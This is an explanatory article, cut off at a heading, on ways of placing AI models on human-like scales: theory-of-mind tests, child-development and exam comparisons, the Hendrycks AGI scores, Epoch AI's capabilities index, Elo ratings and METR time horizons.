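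GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, 40 people recruited online who had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind. The people used a click-and-drag display while the models worked in text, so the conditions weren't identical. The characters' setting, such as a hotel or a military base, also affected the models' results more than people's. The logic of the task is the same in either setting, so this looks like a milder form of the weakness Ullman found.

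The third study, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), used games. Models and young adults played 150 rounds as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, against a computerised employer who chooses whether to inspect. The employer tried to anticipate what the player would expect, so playing well required thinking about how one's own moves would affect the employer. GPT-5 earned about as much as the people did. It did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

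GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round in the employee game, far below the adult players. When Sohail and colleagues made it predict the opponent's choice before each move, it averaged 27.8, which was statistically indistinguishable from the human score. A change of question format had similarly affected the "nine-year-old" result. The human level assigned to a model therefore depends on how it is prompted as well as on what it can do.

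These results have weakened two of the early objections. The first was that models fail as soon as the story changes. That was a fair description of GPT-3.5, but the best models handle new alterations much better and have done well on tasks that look little like the originals. The second was that models had memorised the answers, which can't explain much of GPT-5's success at moving characters between rooms or adapting to an opponent. The newest models in these three studies date from 2025, so the results probably understate what models can do at the end of 2026. Contamination is still a good reason to ignore high scores on the classic stories, which have been discussed online even more since 2023.

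### What a pass would mean

In his first version, Kosinski argued that either models that pass these tests have something like theory of mind, or it's possible to pass without it, in which case psychologists can't be sure what decades of tests on children have shown. Ullman rejected this choice. He expected future models to pass both the classic tests and his variations, but argued that we could still doubt that the models had theory of mind while trusting the tests for children. Children learn from far less language than models do, and we have other reasons to think that their minds work like ours. Van Duijn and colleagues added that children's results on such tests correlate with many other social abilities, while researchers had barely begun to study what models' results correlate with.

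*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides some evidence about how models produce the right answers. The study examined the internal workings of two openly available models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, and found a group of components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared in stories about out-of-date photographs, which involve no beliefs, and even in problems that use no natural language. A photograph of a cat in a basket still shows the basket after the cat has moved to the box, and the components seem to process John's belief in a similar way.

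This makes pure memorisation less likely, because a memorised Sally-and-Anne story wouldn't help with photographs. It also means a model can do well on false-belief tasks using a general skill that isn't specific to people. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models have an additional mechanism for beliefs, and they tested much smaller models than GPT-5. Kosinski would probably reply that what matters in practice is whether a system behaves as if it understood other minds, which is a reasonable view for somebody negotiating with one. But a skill that works equally well on photographs gives little reason to expect the model to have a nine-year-old's other abilities.

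The false-belief test can't show what age current models match. By the averages Kosinski used in March 2023, seven-year-olds already solve about 90% of ordinary false-belief tasks, so a model that solves all of them could be at the level of a ten-year-old or a forty-year-old.

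## Can a model be placed at a school, adult or PhD level?

A test of whether a model has reached the level of a school-leaver or a graduate needs harder questions than the false-belief stories and must cover more abilities. *CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents such a test, based on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that children's minds develop in four stages. By about two, children know that things still exist when they can't see them. From two to seven they learn to use symbols, from seven to twelve to reason about physical changes, and after twelve to reason from hypotheses.

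### Tests based on child development

CogLM has 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities. One first-stage question is whether a ball on a table is still there after someone covers it with a cloth. A third-stage question is what the total mass of a stone is after someone cuts it in two. A fourth-stage question involves putting fishing, hiking, yoga and photography in an order that obeys a set of rules.

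To turn scores into ages, Wang and colleagues gave a shorter version to people aged six to twenty. They received 207 questionnaires and kept 141, rejecting those that people had rushed through. They corrected the scores so that random guessing would average zero, and then fitted this formula:

age = b + w₁·S₁ + w₂·S₂ + w₃·S₃ + w₄·S₄

S₁ to S₄ are a person's scores on the four stages, and the fitted weights have the ratio 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. The formula ranked people almost exactly by age on the one-fifth of the questionnaires held back from the fitting. The stage scores below are averages of the published ability scores.

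| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | "Age" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B (a small model from Meta) | 30% | 19% | 15% | 4% | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 74% | 72% | 59% | 25% | 14.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 88% | 64% | 28% | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 83% | 73% | 20.0 |
| Adults | 99% | 90% | 94% | 93% | 21.5 |

GPT-3.5 is comparable to a sixteen-year-old here, whereas Kosinski had compared it first to a nine-year-old and then to a seven-year-old. But it scored only 6.7% on planning, hardly better than guessing, while GPT-4 scored 59% and adults 96%.

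The formula also has a narrow range. Based on the published figures, random guessing would give an age between three and four, and a perfect score would give about 23. OPT's age of six and a half is therefore less impressive than it looks, and even a perfect model would not score much older than GPT-4.

A test designed for much younger children gave almost the opposite result. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) used 4,300 visual changes to toys and household objects. An object might change colour or size, rotate or flip into its mirror image, or the number of objects might change. The test-taker chose what kind of change it was, then exactly how the object had changed, and then which picture showed the same change in a new object.

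Children aged three to five, adults and four models took the test. The models included GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The models were good at spotting what had changed but struggled to specify how it had changed or to apply the change to a new object. On questions about number and reflection, none of them matched a three-year-old. GPT-4 therefore performed at the level of a twenty-year-old on one test and below the level of a three-year-old on some questions in this one.

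Both tests give some evidence that models acquire skills in the same order as children. In CogLM, each model's scores fall from the first stage to the fourth. In KiVA, o1 did best on colour and size, which children notice early, and worse on number, rotation and reflection.

The individual abilities fit Piaget's stages less well. OPT scored slightly below chance on whether hidden objects still exist, which Piaget expected toddlers to know, and 14% on planning. GPT-4 scored 99% on deduction, a fourth-stage ability, but only 90% on knowing that a quantity stays the same when its shape changes, a third-stage ability. CogLM's planning questions are also about four times as long as its questions on hidden objects, so the extra reading could explain part of the drop in scores between them. The models were also trained separately, so to see the order in which a single model acquires its skills,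 researchers would have to test it repeatedly during training.

### What a percentile on an exam means

Exams seem a safer way to assign a level because people know roughly what it takes to pass them. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported a score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers. The score in an earlier paper was 297, enough to pass in every jurisdiction, according to Tech Brew (2024).

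Later debate has mostly been about the "top 10%" figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's score was close to the top 10% when compared with people who took the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing the previous July. The same score would be at about the 68th percentile among July candidates, the 62nd among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed. GPT-4's essays were weaker, at about the 42nd percentile among first-time candidates.

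Martínez thinks the fairest comparison is with people taking the exam for the first time, or with those who passed if the question is how GPT-4 compares with actual lawyers (quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*). The researchers who first studied GPT-4's performance on the exam reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But even if the 90th percentile is right for the February exam, it poorly describes how GPT-4 compares with a typical law graduate.

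Percentiles are also a bad way to measure progress between generations, because they can make steady improvement look like a large jump followed by almost no progress. The reported gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 80 percentile points, which Martínez notes was far larger than on any other exam. If scores follow a bell curve, going from the 10th percentile to the 90th takes an improvement of about 2.6 standard deviations. A second improvement of the same size would add only about ten points, taking the model to about the 99.99th percentile.

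### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to compare models with adults across the whole range of mental abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They make the comparison on ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results.

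Each ability is worth ten points, which the scheme divides among narrower skills. Reasoning, for example, has four points for finding rules from examples, two each for deduction and theory of mind, and one each for planning and adapting to unstated rules. A total of 100 points, or 100%, counts as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
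| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but ten of those points came from images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 couldn't process. GPT-5 still scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating shapes, so the weakness seen on KiVA remained in 2025.

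Researchers often call this profile "jagged", meaning that some abilities are far above a typical person's and others far below. GPT-5 gets full marks for calculus but zero for remembering what a user told it earlier, such as the name of someone introduced the day before or the ending of a novel draft. Most people remember such things without effort, but a language model doesn't normally learn from its conversations.

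Developers can partly get round this by giving the model a long record of earlier conversations to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as long-term memory, because they take a lot of computation and fail when the material covers days or weeks. In the Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. But someone deciding whether to use the system needs to know whether it remembers the grocery list, not how.

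The scores also disagree with other tests of the same model. GPT-4 gets no points for deduction, although it scored 99% on deduction in CogLM. It also gets none for theory of mind, although it had solved three-quarters of Kosinski's tasks. Harder questions and coarse scoring probably explain much of this, since a skill worth two points leaves little room for partial credit. Still, GPT-4's measured level depends on the test, even for a single skill such as deduction.

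### The same average, but different weaknesses

With equal weights, hearing and speed count for as much as mathematics and reasoning. If someone who works only with text leaves out vision, hearing and speed, GPT-4 scores 34% and GPT-5 scores 63%, so GPT-5's total is 1.8 times GPT-4's instead of 2.1 times. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a model with no long-term memory could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

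Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging itself, because it lets strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another. The alternative is a family of averages:

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how much the low ones matter. The formula gives the ordinary average when p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p = −1. When p is very negative, the result is close to the lowest score.

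Take two imaginary assistants with the same ordinary average:

| | Writing | Arithmetic | Planning | Memory | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 53 | 44 | 20 |

Suppose each score is the percentage chance of getting one part of a job right, and the parts are independent. On a job that needs all four abilities once, A succeeds 13% of the time (0.6⁴) and B 8%. On a job that needs just writing and arithmetic, A succeeds 36% of the time and B 64%. Their ordinary averages are the same, so they don't help us choose between A and B. If we chose by lowest score, we would pick A for both jobs, even though B is better at the second.

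Fourati combines the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (the figure Fourati uses) to 24%. The exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight, because they depend on what replaces a zero. A zero for memory would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%, even though a memory that scores 1% is practically as useless as one that scores zero.

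Burnell and colleagues propose measuring ten mental faculties separately. A model and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same private tests, and the model's result for each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats. This would provide the robust comparison with real people that they think existing schemes lack. The percentages would still depend on who is in the sample, as the bar exam showed, but everyone would know whom the model was being compared with. The paper illustrates the method with imaginary systems and gives no scores for real ones.

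There is no newer total from the original scheme either. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. It would be a mistake to use 57% as an estimate for the models that have since replaced GPT-5.

### Beyond PhD level in one kind of work

Newer models have done extremely well at some work that people associate with a PhD. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. Most are what the researchers call "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. Supervisors often give problems like these to graduate students starting research.

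One problem, for example, requires adapting a calculation about a black hole from five dimensions to four. The solver has to find the relevant paper, rework its equations and write a program to solve them. Someone who had co-written the paper needed about a day to solve the problem. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake an expert would have spotted.

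OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under three dollars. It could search the web and write and run programs, but it got no hints from people. Without the web it still solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. Researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. No other model solved the one problem it missed either, and that problem depended partly on a loose reading of the question.

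"PhD level" is too low for this kind of calculation. Chandra and colleagues think some models may already surpass the best human researchers at it, and doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. But calculation comes late in a research project, after someone has chosen a theory and found a question worth answering. In the team's experience, AI agents don't share physicists' taste in problems, and aren't good at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. PhD students are supposed to learn these skills, but the team describes this as an impression it couldn't quantify, so it's much weaker evidence than the 49 correct answers.

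Educational levels also describe models poorly within physics. On the university-level problems in *Physics* (2025), GPT-6 Astra scores 90%, less than its 98% on research problems. That pattern would be very strange in a person, but the two sets have different questions and marking rules, so it doesn't mean that undergraduate work is harder for Astra. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, scores 88% on the university problems but solved only 27 of the 50 research problems (54%). Anyone who looked only at the university scores would think the two models were about equally good at physics.

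When Astra came out in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a test. Researchers have no generally accepted one. Astra's reported results include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the gap between those scores doesn't measure how uneven Astra's abilities are. But more successes in mathematics can't satisfy a standard that requires adult-level performance in every ability.

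### When a label is useful

School and age labels are useful for quick explanations. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2022 may not know how to interpret a benchmark score, but will understand that models have gone from making mistakes in school arithmetic to doing a physicist's calculations. The labels are usually in the right order, which may be enough for this purpose.

Models that score better on one test also tend to score better on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found this in 2024 when they compared 591 models on 12 tests. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that such correlations don't show how a model works, and that researchers need separate evidence before assuming that a human ability category means the same thing for a model.

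A label is less likely to mislead when it names the task. Murati's "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" limited the claim to certain tasks but didn't say which ones. "Solves calculations that would take an expert a day" is better because it doesn't encourage readers to assume the model can do everything else a person with a PhD can.

Those guesses can be too high or too low. An employer can expect a twenty-year-old to remember on Tuesday what she learned on Monday, but GPT-4's "age" of twenty gave no reason to expect that of the model. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that made a change on request and then, when asked, said the change was a bad idea. The post compares it to a hairdresser who gives you the haircut you wanted and then tells you it looks awful, and argues that such models are shallow compared with a twelve-year-old. But a model can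 work on fluid flow, black holes and particle physics in the same afternoon, which no twelve-year-old or professor could do.

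## How can models from different years be put on one scale?

Giving two models the same benchmark shows how far apart they are only if their abilities are broadly similar. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and a terrible one will both score 0%, while a good model and an excellent one will both score 100%. (On multiple-choice questions with four options, the floor is about 25% because of guessing.) Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho and Denain work.

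The hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath went from mostly unsolved to saturated in less than a year. Among the leading models of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5%, GPT-5 Pro 20% and GPT-5.2 32%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* gives 27% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, and 56% for Opus 4.8, released in May. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% in September, and the best score is now 100%.

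A model much better than Astra could therefore beat it by only two percentage points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would presumably both have scored close to zero, so the benchmark can't show the difference between them either. A chart of these scores would be flat for years, then very steep, then flat again, even if the models had improved steadily.

### One curve for every benchmark

Ho and Denain's solution is to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. It uses item response theory, the same family of methods that puts school tests for different ages on one scale. The main difference is that the school version deals with pupils and single questions, while the ECI deals with models and whole benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows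 this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%. The slope α, or discrimination, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes D. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When α is 1, the formula is the Rasch model from school testing.

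To get from a score to a capability, we turn the formula round:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27%. If α is 1, Fable 5 lies about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because 0.88 / 0.12 is 7.3 and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro lies about 1 unit below it, because 0.27 / 0.73 is 0.37 and the natural logarithm of 0.37 is about −1. The two models are therefore about 3 units apart.

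By the same arithmetic, the 24-point gap between GPT-5.2's 32% and Opus 4.8's 56% is about 1 unit. The gap between Fable 5's 88% and Astra's 98% is only ten points but 1.9 units, because Astra made a sixth as many errors as Fable 5. Estimates this close to 100% are unreliable, though, because they can depend on a single question. On a 50-question test, 98% means one mistake, and a perfect score would make the formula's estimate of capability infinite.

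Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose index scores are close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

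### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark and scored 27%, and a new model took only a hard one and scored 88%. We can't compare them yet, because we don't know how much harder the hard benchmark is. But suppose a third model, released between the two, took both. It scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. With α at 1 for both benchmarks, the calculation goes like this:

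- The middle model is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder.
- The new model is 2 units above the hard benchmark, and so 5 units above the easy one.
- The old model is 1 unit below the easy benchmark, so the new model is 6 units ahead of it.

Neither benchmark alone could have shown this. The formula predicts that the new model would score 99% on the easy benchmark and the old model 2% on the hard one.

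A faulty link distorts the comparison. If the middle model's developer had trained it specially for the hard benchmark and it had scored 50%, that benchmark would seem only 2 units harder, and the gap between the old and new models would shrink from 6 units to 5. This is why the index needs many overlapping results. Ho and colleagues combined around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The public index used 41 benchmarks in the middle of 2026, and it was tracking 248 models by the time Epoch AI published *Claude Opus 4.5*. Some of the benchmarks are old and would be trivial for current models, but the index needs them to link early models to later ones.

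No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fits so many results exactly, so Epoch AI estimates all three together, looking for values that make the actual scores plausible. It allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and expects less noise near the floor and the ceiling. For example, if scores on a benchmark typically miss the prediction by ten percentage points around 50%, they should miss by about six around 90% and two around 99%. A model is included only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since a model that gets everything right or everything wrong could be almost anywhere on the scale.

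The method doesn't use release dates or the amount of training computation, so if newer models score higher, it's because of their results.

### Where the numbers come from

Benchmark results don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its units. If we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, C − D stays the same, and so does every predicted score. The predictions also stay the same if we multiply every capability and difficulty by ten and divide every slope by ten.

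Epoch AI sets the scale of its index (ECI) by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was about 0.6 in the original paper's units and is about 12 points on the index. GPT-5 can't be called "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the percentage depends on where the zero is. An ECI of 150 is also unrelated to an IQ of 150, since no sample of people took the tests and the average isn't 100.

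These are the scores of some well-known models. The September column comes from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, and the last column from its later pages on individual models.

| Model | Released | September 2026 score (90% range) | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 113 (105–118) | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 (121–130) | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 (124–131) | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 (141–144) | |
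| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153 (152–155) | 155 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 158 (156–160) | 160 |
| Best model in late 2026 | | | 173 |

The two columns differ because Epoch AI re-estimates every model whenever it adds results, and because it changed its statistical method during the autumn. It calculated the September ranges by refitting the index 500 times on resampled data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the switch to a method that starts with a wide range of possible values and weights them by how well they account for the scores. Barry considers the new method's uncertainty estimates better justified.

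Scores from different months shouldn't be mixed, because a model's score can change after its release. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 166, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra then shared first place. The top two are now Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.2 ranked second of 151 models when it was released and now ranks 44th of 242.

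The ranges are widest for old and weak models. StableLM, a small model from April 2023, scored 54 in September, with a range from 33 to 72. That 39-point range is wider than the 36-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, released over seven months, scored 113, 118 and 114, and their ranges overlap so much that the rise and fall may well be noise. Epoch AI fixes the scores of two models, so each range describes a model's position relative to those two. The ranges don't account for the possibility that the benchmarks measure the wrong things.

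### How much one number can hold

Ho and colleagues call the assumption that a single number can capture a model's capability "over-simplified". How much this matters depends on which models we compare. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 came out six months apart and are eight points apart on the later index. Over that period, Anthropic's score rose on all four of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.8 |
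|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 5% | 56% |
| Chess puzzles | 14% | 52% |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual questions) | 46% | 53% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 86% | 91% |

A single number summarises that improvement fairly well, since Opus 4.8 is better at everything in the table. But it doesn't show that mathematics improved far more than factual knowledge, and it works less well for comparing models with similar overall scores. GPT-5 Pro has 151 points, one fewer than Opus 4.5, so the formula predicts that they will score nearly the same on any benchmark. Yet GPT-5 Pro solved 48% of the chess puzzles, more than three times as many as Opus 4.5.

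Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate scores for some subjects. At its launch, Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The first score means that Astra did as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general score of 170. Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering, as Lee reports, so a programmer choosing between them by general score would have picked the weaker model for the job.

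Epoch AI acknowledges several limits of its index. A score is informative only when compared with other models' scores. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that depends on the statistical model, and other things we care about may not rise in proportion. A specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field. Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do so more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the best closed ones than they are. Developers may also report only their most flattering results, and Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

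Benchmarks also include only tasks that somebody has found a way to score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

The newest models also pose a technical problem, because the method can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100%. Epoch AI changes these to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. It might, because under the formula, a score of 99.9% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99% puts it only 22 points above. The effect on a model's overall score should be much smaller, because its other results count as well.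 But the best scores are already above 90% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, SimpleQA Verified and GPQA Diamond, so the index will become less reliable for the top models unless Epoch AI keeps adding harder benchmarks.

The index has no human score. Adding one would be difficult because the index gives each benchmark a single difficulty, and people and models often find different tasks hard.

### Head-to-head ratings

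The main alternative to scoring models on fixed questions is to compare them with each other. Two models get the same request, such as "write a letter to my landlord about the broken boiler", and a judge picks the better answer. This works even when no answer is "correct". The best-known way to turn the results into ratings is the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is:

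P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the result was unexpected.

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve but estimates all the ratings together from the full set of results, so the order of the games makes no difference. That suits AI models better, because a released model normally stays the same until its developer replaces it. A chess player may improve within months, so recent games should count for more.

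One example is GDPval-AA, a test of office work run by Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) rates that model at 1,932. Opus 4.8 had 1,890. On the usual Elo scale, a 42-point lead means Fable 5 should beat Opus 4.8 about 56% of the time. The Decoder describes the difference as a 2.2% rise, but that percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero is as arbitrary as the ECI's.

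Head-to-head ratings can also link models that have never been compared directly, by using opponents they share. The ratings don't depend on a fixed set of questions that strong models can max out, but a lopsided matchup still reveals little about the size of the gap. A model rated 800 points above its opponent wins 99% of the time, and one rated 1,200 points above wins 99.9%, so telling those leads apart would take several hundred games.

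The ratings also depend on the judges, who may prefer a confident, well-presented answer to a correct one, and collecting their votes takes time and money. Ho and colleagues cite the ability to reuse existing benchmark results as an advantage of their method. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style tests out of the ECI because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

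## How long a task can a model finish, and how fast is that growing?

ECI points and Elo ratings have no meaning outside their own scales, so it's hard to say what a ten-point gain lets a model do. METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for the same work. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The chart of these horizons is now one of the best-known in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who post it on social media are often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

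### How METR times people and tests models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets:

- SWAA has 66 tiny steps in a programmer's work, which take people between one and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is a shell script, and the right answer is "run.sh".
- HCAST has 97 tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. They include looking up a fact on Wikipedia (one minute), fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and writing a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes).
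- RE-Bench has seven difficult machine-learning research tasks, all rated at eight hours.

The tiny steps are there for the sake of the oldest models, which fail almost everything longer.

To find out how long the tasks take, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the models and worked as fast as they could. Their 800 or so attempts took 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

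Each model works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it do things like run commands and edit files. In the 2025 study, each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR now uses six attempts. Software scores each attempt, and METR converts the score into success or failure. On RE-Bench, success means matching the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. METR also gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four.

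METR then fits this curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The main difference from the ECI is that Epoch AI works out a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR sets a task's difficulty by how long people take.

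With natural logarithms, the formula says that the odds of success are (h/t)^α. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. A chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and two hours is four times 30 minutes, so 4^α = 4 and α = 1. The odds for any other task are then just two hours divided by its length:

| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
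|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 0.5 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 0.25 | 20% |

The 20% figure at eight hours depends on the shape of the curve, which is symmetrical when we plot task length on a logarithmic axis. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that success decays like a radioactive substance. In that case, this model's chance of success would halve with every extra two hours, to 25% at four hours and 6% at eight.

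### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, because METR uses human working time as a measure of difficulty. The most common misreading is that the model can work alone for two hours. A model that runs for eight hours without finishing anything doesn't have an eight-hour horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they type faster and look fewer things up. A model might therefore finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

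A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far above or below 50%. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who repeatedly gives GPT-5 the same kind of task may therefore find that it almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

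A model also can't get a longer horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

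### From two seconds to five hours

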